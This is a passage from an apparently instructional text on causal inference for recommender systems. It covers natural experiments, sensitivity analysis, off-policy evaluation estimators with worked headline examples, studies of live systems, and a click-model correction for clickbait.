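Outsiders can't randomise what a company shows, and companies sometimes decide an experiment would cost too much. A *natural experiment* instead uses an event that changes the action for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, used such events to estimate how many visits Amazon's recommendations caused.

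About 30% of visits to product pages in the data came from clicks on recommendations, but many of those visits would have happened without the recommendation. Someone looking at winter gloves may click on a recommended hat, but might otherwise have searched for a hat and reached the same page.

In the causal graph, demand for the gloves and demand for the hat go together, which leaves a back-door path:

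visits to gloves ← demand for gloves ↔ demand for hat → clicks from gloves to hat

The double arrow stands for unknown shared causes, such as cold weather. Nobody records demand, so an analyst can't adjust for it to block the path.

The researchers looked instead for shocks, meaning sudden jumps in visits to one product. Their data covered 23.4 million visits over nine months by 2.1 million people who had agreed to share their browsing through a toolbar. A jump counted as a shock if the day's visits were at least five times each of three figures: the product's usual level, the previous day's visits and the daily average for the week before. They found 4,774 shocks.

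A shock doesn't remove the confounding if it also raises interest in the recommended product. When the writer George Saunders appeared on a television show to promote one book, viewers may have become curious about his others. The researchers therefore checked how many people reached the recommended products directly, by search or browsing. They kept a shock only if these direct visits varied by at most 30% of the size of the shock. About nine in ten shocks passed.

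In an invented example, a page normally gets 100 visits a week, which lead to 12 clicks on recommended products. One day a shock brings 200 extra visits and 6 extra clicks.

- The extra visits lead to clicks at a rate of 6/200 = 3%.
- At that rate, the normal 100 visits would cause 3 clicks.
- The recommendations therefore caused 3 of the usual 12 clicks, or 25%.

The real figures were close to these, with a click rate of about 3% and a causal share of about a quarter. The researchers consider that share an upper limit, so at least 75% of the clicks would probably have happened anyway.

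The estimate assumes that visitors during a shock are like ordinary visitors, and the data only partly support this. A larger share of them than usual had a strong interest in the product's category, and ebooks had a disproportionate number of shocks. Discounts could also have made the first product unusually attractive, although the researchers found no noticeable price changes for the 30 products they checked by hand. They got similar results when they used other definitions of a shock and when they left out the holiday season.

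If the estimate holds for all recommendation traffic, recommendations cause about 8% of page visits on Amazon. Recommendations raised page views by 5% to 9% in a randomised experiment with 600,000 users of a Latin American shopping site. The agreement is encouraging, but the experiment can't confirm the Amazon figure because it was on a different site.

The other three quarters of clicks may still have been useful, because a link saves the shopper a search. But a company that credits every click to its recommender will expect removing the recommender to reduce traffic about four times as much as it really would.

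### Testing for an unrecorded cause

Sharma and colleagues checked direct visits because a clean shock would leave them unchanged. A *negative control* generalises this check. The analyst repeats the analysis on an outcome that the action can't affect but the likely confounders can. Any association that remains must come from something other than the action.

For the news site, clicks on an article that readers saw the day before would serve as a negative control, because today's headline can't change them. Suppose 30% of habitual readers and 10% of occasional readers clicked on yesterday's article. Then

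- among readers who saw the teaser, the rate is 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 10% = 28%;
- among readers who saw the plain headline, it is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 10% = 12%.

The 16-point gap shows that the groups differed before anyone saw a headline. The gap disappears within each reader type, as the editors would expect if the adjustment had worked. A remaining gap would have shown that reader type did not account for all the differences between the groups.

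The same kind of test exposed confounding in research on flu vaccines. Vaccinated older people died less often than unvaccinated ones even before the flu season began, when the vaccine could hardly have been the reason. Healthier people had evidently been more likely to get vaccinated.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the test can miss some confounders. Yesterday's clicks would reflect a reader's general readiness to click but not an interest in council budgets, and that interest could still confound the comparison between the headlines.

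*Sensitivity analysis* is used instead to estimate how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose the editors were unsure whether their site's rule used only reader type. After adjustment, the plain headline leads to 18/12 = 1.5 times as many satisfied reads as the teaser. The editors would need to know whether some unrecorded trait, such as an interest in local politics, could account for the whole difference.

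Let r be the number of times as common the trait is among readers who saw the plain headline as among readers of the same type who saw the teaser. Let s be the number of times as likely a satisfied read is with the trait as without it. A mathematical result says that the trait can change the ratio between the headlines by a factor of at most

B = r × s / (r + s − 1)

The *E-value*, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, is the size that r and s would both need in order to explain a ratio R completely. Setting r = s = E and B = R gives

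- E² / (2E − 1) = R;
- E² − 2RE + R = 0;
- E = R + √(R × (R − 1)).

For R = 1.5, the E-value is 1.5 + √0.75, or about 2.37. If the headlines made no difference, the trait would have to be at least 2.37 times as common among those who saw the plain headline and make a satisfied read at least 2.37 times as likely. If one of these ratios were smaller, the other would have to be larger. With r = 2, for example, s would have to be at least 3.

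Whether 2.37 is reassuring depends on how strong confounders usually are in such a log. Reader type is one example. Habitual readers were nine times as common in the teaser's audience as in the plain headline's, and they were twice as likely to have a satisfied read. The formula gives 9 × 2 / (9 + 2 − 1) = 1.8, so reader type could have changed the ratio by a factor of up to 1.8. Adjusting for it changed the ratio by a factor of about 1.73, from 13.2/15.2 = 0.87 in the raw totals to 1.5. Another trait as influential as reader type could therefore explain the whole result. Recommenders choose items based on how users differ, so confounders this strong are plausible in their logs.

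The ratio of 1.5 is uncertain because two of the log's four groups contain only 100 readers each. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.07 to 2.11. The E-value for the lower end is only 1.33, so a fairly weak confounder would be enough to make the data compatible with no effect.

An E-value doesn't give the probability that such a confounder exists. The editors would learn more by reading the code that chose the headlines. In the invented example, the code used only reader type and chance, so there could be no hidden confounder.

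### Adjustment compared with Facebook's experiments

*Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019) reports that most firms judge their ads using ordinary business data, because they can't or don't run experiments. Comparing people who saw an ad with people who didn't can mislead, because platforms try to show ads to people who are likely to respond, and some of them would have bought the product anyway.

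In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) analysed 663 American advertising experiments run on Facebook between November 2019 and March 2020. In each, Facebook had randomly withheld the ads from a control group. The researchers used that group to calculate the true *lift*, the percentage by which seeing the ads raised the rate of an outcome among the people who saw them. If 1.2% of them bought something and 1% would have without the ads, the lift is 20%.

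They then ignored the control group and tried to recover the same lift by comparing people who had seen the ads with eligible people who had not. An advertiser who ran no experiment would be in the same position, but with much worse data. The researchers had more than 5,000 features, including age, interests, past purchases and Facebook's own predictions of how each user would respond.

They tried propensity matching and double machine learning. In propensity matching, a model predicts each user's chance of seeing the ad, and the analyst compares users who saw it with users who didn't but had about the same chance. Double machine learning adds a second model that predicts the outcome, and combines the two so that small errors in either have less effect on the estimate.

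| Outcome | Median lift, experiment | Median lift, double machine learning | Median lift, matching |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Adding to a basket and similar steps | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Purchase and similar outcomes | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Even the better method made the typical ad look about three to five times as effective as it was. For a single campaign, its estimate typically missed the experimental lift by 115 percentage points for page views and 57 for purchases. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava, 2023), a smaller study, found that every method was off by a factor of three on purchases in half of 15 experiments.

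Double machine learning still came closer to the experimental result than the raw comparison in about four out of five cases, and removed at least half of the error in more than half of them. Both adjustment methods did better when a campaign was aimed at new customers than when it targeted people who had already dealt with the advertiser. They also did better when few people would have responded without the ad, since there was then less prior interest to mistake for an effect of the ad.

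Gordon and colleagues attribute the errors more to the data than to the models. Facebook holds an auction each time an ad space opens, and a user sees a particular ad only if it takes part, wins and reaches the screen. Platforms don't usually keep the details of every auction, because the storage and engineering would cost too much, and even five thousand facts about a user can't replace the few that decided the auction. All three researchers were on Facebook's or Meta's payroll, two of them part-time, but the results hardly favour the company, since they show that the cheaper methods made its ads look better.

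The best counterexample comes from Netflix, where Zielnicki and colleagues modelled viewers' choices from ordinary logs. They assumed that differences in what the recommender showed were as good as random once they accounted for the information it had used. They then tested how well the model predicted substitution, meaning which titles people turn to when another becomes less available. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the results of an experiment that randomly made some kinds of title more or less prominent.

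Much of the difference may arise because the Netflix analysts had the information their recommender used, whereas the Facebook researchers lacked the auction records. The tests also differed. A model can predict well which titles replace one another and still misjudge how much recommendations add overall, and a correlation alone wouldn't reveal that error.

The Netflix model also shows how misleading it can be to make a raw comparison between the chance that someone who was recommended a title watches it and the chance for an average user who wasn't. About 51% of the difference arises because the recommender picks people who were more likely to watch anyway. Another 42% arises because it picks people on whom a recommendation has an unusually large effect, and only 7% is the effect a recommendation would have on anyone.

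Errors in adjusted estimates matter when they change a decision. An advertiser who breaks even at a lift of 10% should continue a campaign whether its lift is 29% or 83%, so confusing the two is harmless. But if the true lift is 5% and the estimate is 24%, the same advertiser would keep paying for a campaign that loses money. Dividing every estimate by three or four wouldn't solve this, because the size of the error varies widely between campaigns.

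Adjustment is easiest to defend when a team knows the rule that chose the items and has stored everything the rule used. Without those records, even thousands of other features may not be enough, and nobody can tell from the log alone how large the remaining error is. As a compromise, Gordon and colleagues suggest running experiments on some campaigns to learn how measurements that don't need an experiment relate to the true lift. The correction of Kuaishou's category averages worked similarly. In both cases the accuracy of the correction depends on the latest experiment, so the company has to keep randomising.

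## Counterfactual evaluation: scoring a new policy from old logs

A team that knows how the items shown in its logs were chosen can use those logs to estimate how a policy that has never run would have performed. This is called *counterfactual evaluation*, or off-policy evaluation. Companies use it to decide which policies to A/B test, since every live test takes time and money and may give users a worse product.

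The *value* of a policy is the average outcome the site would get if it used that policy for every reader:

V(π) = E[ Σ π(a | x) × E[Y(a) | x] ]

Here x is the information the site has about a reader, and π(a | x) is the probability that the policy shows that reader headline a. The sum is over headlines, and the outer average is over readers. The outcome Y can be a click, a satisfied read or anything else the site records.

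### Inverse propensity weighting

Under the policy "always plain", every habitual reader would see the plain headline, but in the example log only one in ten did. Each of those showings therefore has to count for ten. The *inverse propensity estimator* gives each row of the log a weight w, which is the new policy's probability of making the recorded choice divided by the logging policy's probability π₀:

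w = π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)

V̂(π) = (1/n) × Σ (w × y)

where n is the number of rows and y is the outcome in each row. For "always plain", every teaser row has weight 0. A plain-headline row has weight 1/0.1 = 10 for a habitual reader and 1/0.9, or about 1.1, for an occasional one. The weighted number of satisfied reads is

24/0.1 + 108/0.9 = 240 + 120 = 360

which is 18% of 2,000 readers, the same figure that the adjustment formula gave. The adjustment formula needs an outcome rate for every combination of reader and item, which becomes impractical once x includes a reader's whole history. The weights need only the propensity of the item that the site showed.

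The same log can score any other way of assigning the two headlines:

| Policy | Clicks | Satisfied reads |
|---|---:|---:|
| Always teaser | 30% | 12% |
| Always plain | 22.5% | 18% |
| Teaser for habitual readers, plain for occasional | 27.5% | 14% |
| Plain for habitual readers, teaser for occasional | 25% | 16% |

The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the logging would equal the true value. Among readers with the same x, the site shows headline a with probability π₀(a | x), so the average of w × y is

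Σ π₀(a | x) × [π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)] × E[Y(a) | x] = Σ π(a | x) × E[Y(a) | x]

The logging propensities cancel, and averaging over readers gives V(π). The derivation relies on four assumptions:

- *Overlap.* The logging policy must sometimes have taken every action the new policy would take. If the site had never shown habitual readers the plain headline, their 240 weighted reads would be missing and the formula would return 6% without any warning.
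- *Correct propensities.* If the site had really shown habitual readers the plain headline 20% of the time while recording 10%, the estimate would be about 30%.
- *No unrecorded confounder.* Among readers with the same x, those who saw a headline must be typical of the rest.
- *No interference.* A reader's outcome must not depend on what other readers saw.

None of these assumptions concerns whether y is a good outcome to aim for. "Always teaser" still beats "always plain" on clicks, 30% to 22.5%, because weighting corrects for confounding but not for the choice of proxy.

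Diaz (2021), in *On Evaluating Session-Based Recommendation with Implicit Feedback*, lists more reasons logged behaviour may not reflect preferences, even after such a correction. Many streaming services play the top recommendation if the user does nothing for a few seconds, so the log can record a choice the user never made. People also choose differently in advance than they do on the spot. In one experiment, they picked "highbrow" films when asked days ahead and "lowbrow" ones when asked on the day. The article is a position paper and doesn't measure how often these problems change which system scores best.

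### How much data the weights leave

Large weights make an estimate depend on few readers. A common measure of this is the *effective sample size*:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

For "always plain", the 100 habitual readers have weight 10 and the 900 occasional ones about 1.1. The weights add up to 2,000 and their squares to about 11,111, so the effective sample size is 2,000²/11,111 = 360. This means the 1,000 plain-headline rows are roughly as informative as 360 equally weighted rows. The estimate of 18% has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, twice the standard error the site would get by showing the plain headline to 1,000 readers picked at random.

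The effective sample size depends on the policy being evaluated. The site already mostly gave the teaser to habitual readers and the plain headline to occasional ones, so a policy that always does this has an effective sample size of 1,800. The reverse policy has an effective sample size of 200. A log therefore provides the least information about the policies that differ most from the one that produced it, which are often the ones a team most wants to learn about.

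### Estimators that trade bias for variance

Chance differences in who sees each headline can distort the simple estimator. Suppose the site had shown the plain headline to 125 habitual readers instead of 100, and 30 of them (24%, as before) had a satisfied read. A deviation that large would be rare, but it makes the arithmetic clear. The estimate would rise from 18% to 21%, although no group of readers behaved differently. If every reader in this example had been satisfied, the formula would return 112.5%.

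The *self-normalised estimator* divides by the total weight instead of the number of rows:

V̂ = Σ (w × y) / Σ w

It gives 18.7% in the first case and 100% in the second. Its bias is small and disappears as the log grows, and its variance is usually lower.

*Clipping* caps the weights or, as in the Bing study described below, sets any weight above a limit to zero. This lowers the variance but biases the estimate downwards. In the example, setting weights above 5 to zero removes habitual readers from the estimate for "always plain", which scores 6%, and occasional readers from the estimate for "always teaser", which scores 8%, so the worse headline scores higher. Bing's researchers guarded against this by also calculating how much weight they had discarded. In the example, the remaining weights average 0.5, so half of the new policy's choices are unaccounted for, and the satisfaction rate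 among those could be anything from 0 to 100%. Before allowing for sampling error, the true value therefore lies between 6% and 56% for "always plain" and between 8% and 58% for "always teaser", so the clipped log can't show which is better.

The *direct method* does without propensities. It fits a model q̂(x, a) that predicts the outcome for each reader and headline, then averages its predictions over the choices the new policy would make:

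V̂ = (1/n) × Σ q̂(x, π), where q̂(x, π) = Σ π(a | x) × q̂(x, a)

A model-based estimate usually has low variance, but any systematic error in the model biases it. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) explain in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* that the model is typically fitted without regard to the new policy, so it may be most accurate for choices that policy would never make.

The *doubly robust estimator* starts with the model's prediction and uses the weights to correct its errors:

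V̂ = (1/n) × Σ [ q̂(x, π) + w × (y − q̂(x, a)) ]

Take a poor model that ignores reader type and predicts 13.2% satisfied reads for everyone who sees the plain headline, which is the raw rate in the log. Among the 100 habitual readers who saw it, the model predicts 13.2 satisfied reads and the log has 24, a shortfall of 10.8. Among the 900 occasional readers it predicts 118.8 against 108, an excess of 10.8. The correction is

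(10.8/0.1 − 10.8/0.9) / 2,000 = (108 − 12) / 2,000 = 4.8 percentage points

and 13.2% + 4.8% = 18%. A good model can make up for bad propensities in the same way, because its errors average zero and the wrong weights then have nothing to multiply. The next table repeats the calculation for "always plain" with the true propensities and with a single propensity of 0.5 for everybody, which is the plain headline's overall share of the log.

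| Estimator | True propensities | Same propensity for everyone |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inverse propensity | 18% | 13.2% |
| Direct method, model uses reader type | 18% | 18% |
| Direct method, model ignores reader type | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| Doubly robust, model uses reader type | 18% | 18% |
| Doubly robust, model ignores reader type | 18% | 13.2% |

Dudík and colleagues report that the doubly robust estimator outperformed both of the methods it combines, reward modeling and inverse propensity weighting, throughout their experiments. But when the reward model is badly specified, the estimator's error can exceed that of inverse propensity weighting alone, as Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020) note in *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*.

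These methods are more alike than their formulas suggest. Gupta (2025), in *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, treats several of them as ways to subtract a baseline from the outcome before weighting it. With a constant baseline β, the estimate is

β + (1/n) × Σ w × (y − β)

Setting β to 0 gives the inverse propensity estimator, and setting it to the self-normalised estimate returns that same estimate. Gupta derives the β that minimises the variance. For "always plain" it is about 0.24, which would reduce the standard error from 2.5 points to 2.2. The doubly robust estimator replaces the constant β with a prediction for each row, and with a perfect model its standard error would also be 2.2 points. Half of the answer still depends on the same 100 habitual readers, whichever formula we use.

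### Tests on live systems

Researchers can check these methods by deploying the new policy and comparing the result with the forecast. An early test used Yahoo's front page, where a box called "Today" featured one news story at a time. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) used about 40 million events from ten days in November 2009, when Yahoo showed one group of visitors stories picked at random from a pool of about 20.

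Their method, called replay, goes through the random log one event at a time. It keeps an event if the new policy would have picked the story the visitor saw, and discards it otherwise. Every story had the same chance of appearing, so the kept events are a fair sample of what the policy would have encountered, and for a fixed policy their average equals the self-normalised estimate. Replay can also score an algorithm that learns as it goes, because the algorithm learns only from the kept events. However, with 20 stories, replay discards 95% of events.

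A second group of visitors saw whichever story Yahoo's own system rated highest at the time. Replay's forecasts of that policy's click rate were very close to the actual rates, both for individual stories and for each day overall. Unlike the first group, these visitors often saw the same story repeatedly, which presumably made them less likely to click on it, so the researchers counted consecutive views of a story as one for the comparison.

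Absolute click rates were harder to forecast for the learning algorithms. Editors sometimes forced a story into the box for a fixed period, and the log didn't record these rules. Li and colleagues therefore compared algorithms by the ratio of forecast to actual click rate, which should be the same for all of them if the rules affect them equally. The ratios for two simple algorithms moved together almost exactly over 16 days, with a slope of 1.02. The slope between a simple algorithm and a fully personalised one was 1.11. Replay could still rank systems that differed widely, but a discrepancy of that size could hide a lead of a few per cent or create a false one.

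Showing random stories to a share of visitors is tolerable when editors have approved all 20. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), by Léon Bottou and colleagues, describes a gentler kind of randomisation, used for advertising on Microsoft's search engine Bing. Bing set a minimum score, called a reserve, that an ad needed to appear in the prominent position above the search results. On each page in the experiment, the system multiplied the reserves by a random number that averaged 1 and fell between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. The researchers collected 22 million result pages over five weeks.

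They then asked what would have happened with higher or lower reserves. Each page's weight is the probability density of its multiplier under the new setting divided by its density under the old one. The auction, the users and the rest of the system are the same under both settings, so they cancel out of the ratio and nobody has to model them. To simulate reserves 18% lower on average, a page with a multiplier of 0.8 gets a weight of about 1.2, and a page with a multiplier of 1.2 gets a weight of about 0.5.

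A second group of pages actually ran with reserves about 18% lower, and its number of prominent ads, clicks and revenue per page closely matched the forecasts. The randomisation slightly increased the number of prominent ads but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

However, the method could evaluate only a limited range of changes. With this spread of multipliers, changing the reserves by 18% leaves an effective sample of about 65% of the pages, but halving them leaves only about 0.5%. The researchers' uncertainty ranges therefore grew sharply outside the settings tested in the experiment.

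Bing randomised pages regardless of who was viewing them, so one person could see several settings. The forecasts therefore describe the immediate response to a page. They don't account for users tiring of ads or advertisers changing their bids. The paper warns that a company could easily raise revenue at the expense of users and advertisers, and recommends also tracking measures such as human ratings of ad relevance.

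Outsiders need a public log from at least two policies to compare estimators, and neither company's test provided one. Saito and colleagues released such a log from ZOZOTOWN, Japan's largest online fashion shop. For seven days in November 2019, the shop chose at random between two policies for each impression. One picked items uniformly at random. The other used Thompson sampling, which shows an item more often the more likely it seems to be the best. In the largest of three campaigns, with 80 items, the click rate was 0.35% over 1.4 million impressions for the random policy and 0.50% over 12.2 million for Thompson sampling. A researcher can use one policy's log to estimate the other's click rate, then check the estimate against the actual rate.

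The release includes the propensities and the code of both policies. It assumes that a click depends only on the item and its position, not on the other two items displayed, which may not hold for clothes that people compare. Clicks are also rare, so small samples give imprecise estimates. *Evaluating the Robustness of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) tests estimators on samples of 30,000 and 300,000 impressions from this campaign. At the random policy's click rate, 30,000 impressions contain about 105 clicks, so the click rate is uncertain by about 10% even before any weighting.

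### A missing confounder that passes the checks

Researchers at Bing and ZOZOTOWN knew the propensities because they had access to the systems that produced them. Outsiders often have to estimate them from how often each item appears in a log. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) identifies the deployed recommender as a confounder when researchers compare new systems on its log, and corrects for it with estimated propensities. Jeunen and London (2023), in *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding*, point out that such work often assumes an item's propensity is the same for every user. If the recommender personalised its choices, the information it used to do so becomes an unrecorded confounder.

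They illustrate the danger with two items. A niche item pleases everyone in a minority of users and nobody else, while a general item pleases 70% of all users. The logging policy usually shows each user the item that suits them better. Suppose the minority is 40% of users and the policy makes the wrong choice 10% of the time. Of all users, 36% then see the niche item and like it, while 6% see it and don't, so it pleases 86% of those who see it. Weighting by the item's overall propensity of 0.42 values the policy "always show the niche item" at 86%, although its true value is 40%. The general item is correctly valued at 70%, so the estimates wrongly favor the niche item.

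More data doesn't help. In Jeunen and London's simulations, the estimate still ranked the wrong item higher with two million samples. With a minority of 40%, the estimate ranks the two items correctly only if the logging policy chooses wrongly more than 22% of the time.

A standard check on propensities also fails to detect the error. With correct propensities, the weights should average 1. But when an analyst has estimated each item's propensity as its overall frequency P(a), the average weight is

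Σ P(a) × π(a) / P(a) = Σ π(a) = 1

for any new policy that, like those in the example, treats all users alike. The check passes by construction. Dividing by the total weight changes nothing either, so the self-normalised estimator has the same bias.

The news log shows how this happens. If the editors had lost the column for reader type, they would estimate a propensity of 0.5 for each headline, and inverse propensity weighting would return the raw totals, 15.2% for the teaser and 13.2% for the plain headline. The weights for "always plain" would average exactly 1. If they had the column but hadn't used it, they could catch the mistake by averaging the weights within each group, which would give 0.2 for habitual readers and 1.8 for occasional ones.

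Estimated propensities can be as good as true ones, or better, as long as they account for everything the logging policy used. In the earlier case where 125 habitual readers happened to see the plain headline, using the actual frequency of 12.5% instead of the intended 10% brings the estimate back to 18%.

### Designing the log

The site can save the propensities when it makes each choice instead of estimating them later. Athey and colleagues report that companies don't routinely do this, because calculating the probabilities takes a lot of computation for a large catalogue and many systems draw an item at random without working out how likely it was. In a huge catalogue, each propensity is also tiny, which makes the weights unstable. Some researchers instead weight by the probability of showing an item with similar features, which works only if an item affects the outcome solely through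 those features.

More recent work asks how a site should randomise if it knows that it will want to evaluate new policies later. In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) look for the logging policy that minimises the error of the inverse propensity estimate. If the site knows nothing about the policies it will evaluate or how users will respond, showing every item equally often gives the best protection against the worst case. If it knows both, it can do much better. For one type of user and an outcome of 0 or 1, the variance of the estimate is

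(1/n) × [ Σ π(a)² × μ(a) / π₀(a) − V² ]

where μ(a) is the probability of a click on item a. The expression is smallest when π₀(a) is proportional to π(a) × √μ(a), so the site should favour items that the new policy would show often and that get many clicks.

Logs from a well-chosen policy can give a more accurate estimate of a new policy's click rate than a direct trial, and collect more clicks as well. Suppose the new policy would show two articles equally often, and their click rates are 16% and 4%. The logging policy with the lowest variance shows them in proportion to the square roots of those rates, 0.4 and 0.2, so the first article appears two thirds of the time. The estimate's variance per showing is then 0.08, compared with 0.09 if the site ran the new policy, and 12% of showings get clicks instead of 10%.

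A site that knew the click rates would not need the estimate, so Douglas and colleagues also study partial knowledge. They show that using noisy predictions of the click rates increases the error, and they recommend pulling the predictions towards their average first. If the site plans to compare several policies, it should spread its showings over the choices any of them might make. An even split between the two headlines would have suited the news site's editors much better than the 90/10 rule. With the same 2,000 readers, it would have reduced the standard error for "always plain" from 2.5 percentage points to 1.3, with about 20 fewer clicks.

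The gains can be much bigger for large catalogues. In one simulation with 10,000 items, the new policy picked evenly among the ten best. A thousand showings chosen from the ten items that looked best on noisy predictions gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 showings chosen uniformly from the whole catalogue. Under uniform logging, only one showing in a thousand involves an item the new policy would use, and each of those showings has a weight of 1,000. With a log of 1,000 showings, the estimated click rate is often 0, and a single click on one of those items raises it to 100%. But the comparison favours the concentrated log, because that log contained most of the new policy's choices. If a policy were built on a different idea of what users like, the log might contain none of its choices.

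### Items the old system never offered

Missing overlap is especially likely in recommenders with a retrieval stage. If the old *candidate generator*, the part that draws up the short list, never listed an item for a certain kind of user, the log contains no evidence about how those users would respond to it. *CASP* (Chapagain, 2026) studies how to choose among combinations of generator and ranking model when there is much less evidence about some combinations than others.

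The weight for such a combination is the product of two ratios, one for each stage. Suppose the old system used a certain generator on 5% of requests, and the ranking model then picked a certain item from its list 10% of the time. A new policy that always uses this generator and picks the item half the time gives those rows a weight of (1/0.05) × (0.5/0.1) = 100. The weight would be 20 if only the generator choice had changed and 5 if only the ranking had changed.

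Chapagain's method estimates each policy's value with the doubly robust formula and subtracts a penalty:

score = estimated value − λ × average of w²

The average squared weight limits the variance of the inverse propensity estimate, and dividing the number of rows by this average gives roughly the effective sample size. For "always plain" the average is 5.56, so the effective sample size is about 2,000/5.56, or 360, as before. In simulations and on a partly simulated version of the MovieLens film ratings, the method chose better-supported policies when support and estimated value conflicted. Chapagain doesn't claim that it always finds the policy with the highest value.

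The team sets the constant λ according to how much risk it will accept, and even a small value can change which policy scores highest. With λ = 0.01, "always plain" scores 0.18 − 0.056 = 0.124. Giving the teaser to habitual readers and the plain headline to occasional ones scores higher, at 0.14 − 0.011 = 0.129, although it produces fewer satisfied reads. The penalty favours policies that resemble the old one, much as an ordinary comparison on an old log does. That preference is reasonable if the new policy will go live without further testing. But if the next step is an A/B test, a promising policy with little support in the log may be the most worth testing.

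### Checks before trusting an estimate

A team can run most of the following checks before it acts on a forecast. In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of theoretical results, Steier (2025) advises teams whose logs cover a policy poorly to report a range instead of a single figure and to delay deployment until they have more data.

- Confirm in the code that the recorded propensities are the ones the system used, including any business rules or fallbacks that overrode it.
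- Average the weights within groups of users, times of day and kinds of item, as well as overall. Each average should be close to 1.
- Calculate what share of the new policy's choices the logging policy could never have made. Neither weighting nor a larger log of the same kind will fill that gap.
- Report the effective sample size and the largest weight for each policy, and count how many rows supply half of the estimate.
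- Change the clipping limit and swap the estimator. If the winner changes, the log probably can't settle the question.
- Use the same procedure to forecast a policy that has already run in an A/B test, and compare the forecast with the result.
- Look for interference and for changes since the logging period, such as new articles, repeated views of the same item or writers who have adapted.
- Run a sensitivity analysis on the ranking of the policies.
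- Repeat the evaluation with the recorded outcome closest to the intended goal, even if few users supply it.

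## Subtracting the headline's effect from a click model

Sites that want to show less clickbait often have little besides clicks to learn from. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Clicks can be Cheating*, proposed a correction that learns only from clicks. They train a click model with a separate part for the headline, work out how much of each item's score comes directly from that part, and subtract that amount before ranking.

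The subtraction is called counterfactual inference, but it has little in common with counterfactual evaluation. An analyst who evaluates a policy on old logs reweights outcomes from real users, and can later check the forecast by running the policy. In counterfactual inference, the analyst changes a trained model's inputs, here by removing everything except the headline, and computes a new prediction. This gives the site a different way to rank items, but the site still has to find out whether users are better off with it.

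### Direct and indirect effects

In the causal graph behind an ordinary click model, the headline affects the score only through the model's overall picture of the item:

- exposure features → item
- content features → item
- item → score
- user → score

Wang and colleagues add an arrow from the exposure features directly to the score, because people often click on a title or picture alone. They argue that a model without this arrow can account for such clicks only through the item, so it gives the exposure features too much weight and the content too little. They keep the indirect path from the exposure features through the item to the score, because users also learn from a title what the item is about.

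The item is a mediator in this graph, and the method relies on definitions from Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper first published in 2001. Let Y(x, m) be the outcome when the cause has value x and the mediator has value m, and let M(x) be the value the mediator takes when the cause is x. For a change from x* to x,

- the *total effect* is Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x*));
- the *natural direct effect* is Y(x, M(x*)) − Y(x*, M(x*)), which changes the cause but leaves the mediator as it was;
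- the *total indirect effect* is the difference between the two, Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x*)).

In Pearl's example, a drug gives patients headaches, for which they take aspirin. If a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin, the drug's natural direct effect is zero, because the patient would take no aspirin without it. If a doctor prescribed aspirin whether or not the patient took the drug, the drug would have a direct effect. The size of a direct effect can therefore depend on the level at which the analyst holds the mediator, in this case aspirin.

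The term Y(x, M(x*)) also describes a situation that nobody observes, in which a patient takes the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. Pearl points out that ordinary experiments generally can't measure the natural direct effect without further assumptions. Wang and colleagues can calculate it easily because a trained model returns a score for any combination of inputs. But their result is an effect on the model's score, which may differ from the headline's effect on readers.

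### The formula

The model makes two predictions for each user and item. One is an item score s, based on all the item's features. The other uses only the exposure features, and a standard function converts it to a headline factor h between 0 and 1. The model's overall prediction is s × h.

Training fits both predictions to the same clicks by minimising

error of (s × h) + α × error of the headline prediction

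The second term forces the headline part to predict clicks by itself. The constant α sets this term's weight, and the method worked best with α at 1 or 2.

To estimate the direct effect, Wang and colleagues ask what the model would predict for an item that had only a headline. With no other information, they replace its item score with c, the user's average item score over all items. The prediction becomes c × h, and subtracting it gives

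s × h − c × h = (s − c) × h

Suppose a user's average is 1.5. Item A has an attractive headline, and item B matches the user better.

| | Item score | Headline factor | Score before | Amount subtracted | Score after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Item A | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.80 | 1.35 | 0.45 |
| Item B | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.44 | 0.90 | 0.54 |

The subtraction puts B first, but it doesn't remove the advantage of a good headline. Before the subtraction, A would have led with any item score above 1.6. Afterwards, it needs a score above 2.1. With an item score of 2.2, A would get 0.63 and lead again, although B is still the better match.

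An attractive headline hurts only items that match the user worse than average. An item with a match score of 1.0 gets −0.45 with A's headline and −0.30 with B's. Such items rarely matter, because a recommender shows users the top of the list, where nearly all items match better than average. Among the items people see, a higher headline factor still raises an item's rank.

This is a problem for the news site's editors, who are choosing between two headlines for one article. Suppose the model gives the article the same item score under both. The teaser gets more clicks, so it has the higher headline factor, and the formula ranks it first for every reader whom the article suits better than average. Those readers would see the headline that leads to fewer satisfied reads.

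The survey *Causal Inference in Recommender Systems* (2023) describes the aim as removing the headline's direct influence while keeping its indirect influence. The two can't be cleanly separated here because the model multiplies the headline factor by the item score, so the headline's effect depends on that score. *Longitudinal Mediation Analysis Using Natural Effect Models* (2019) notes that there is more than one way to divide the total effect when a cause and a mediator interact like this. If we hold the item score at its actual value instead of the average, the direct effect is s × h − s × h₀, where h₀ is the factor for a missing headline. Subtracting that leaves s × h₀, which ranks items by item score alone.

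### Results on TikTok and Adressa

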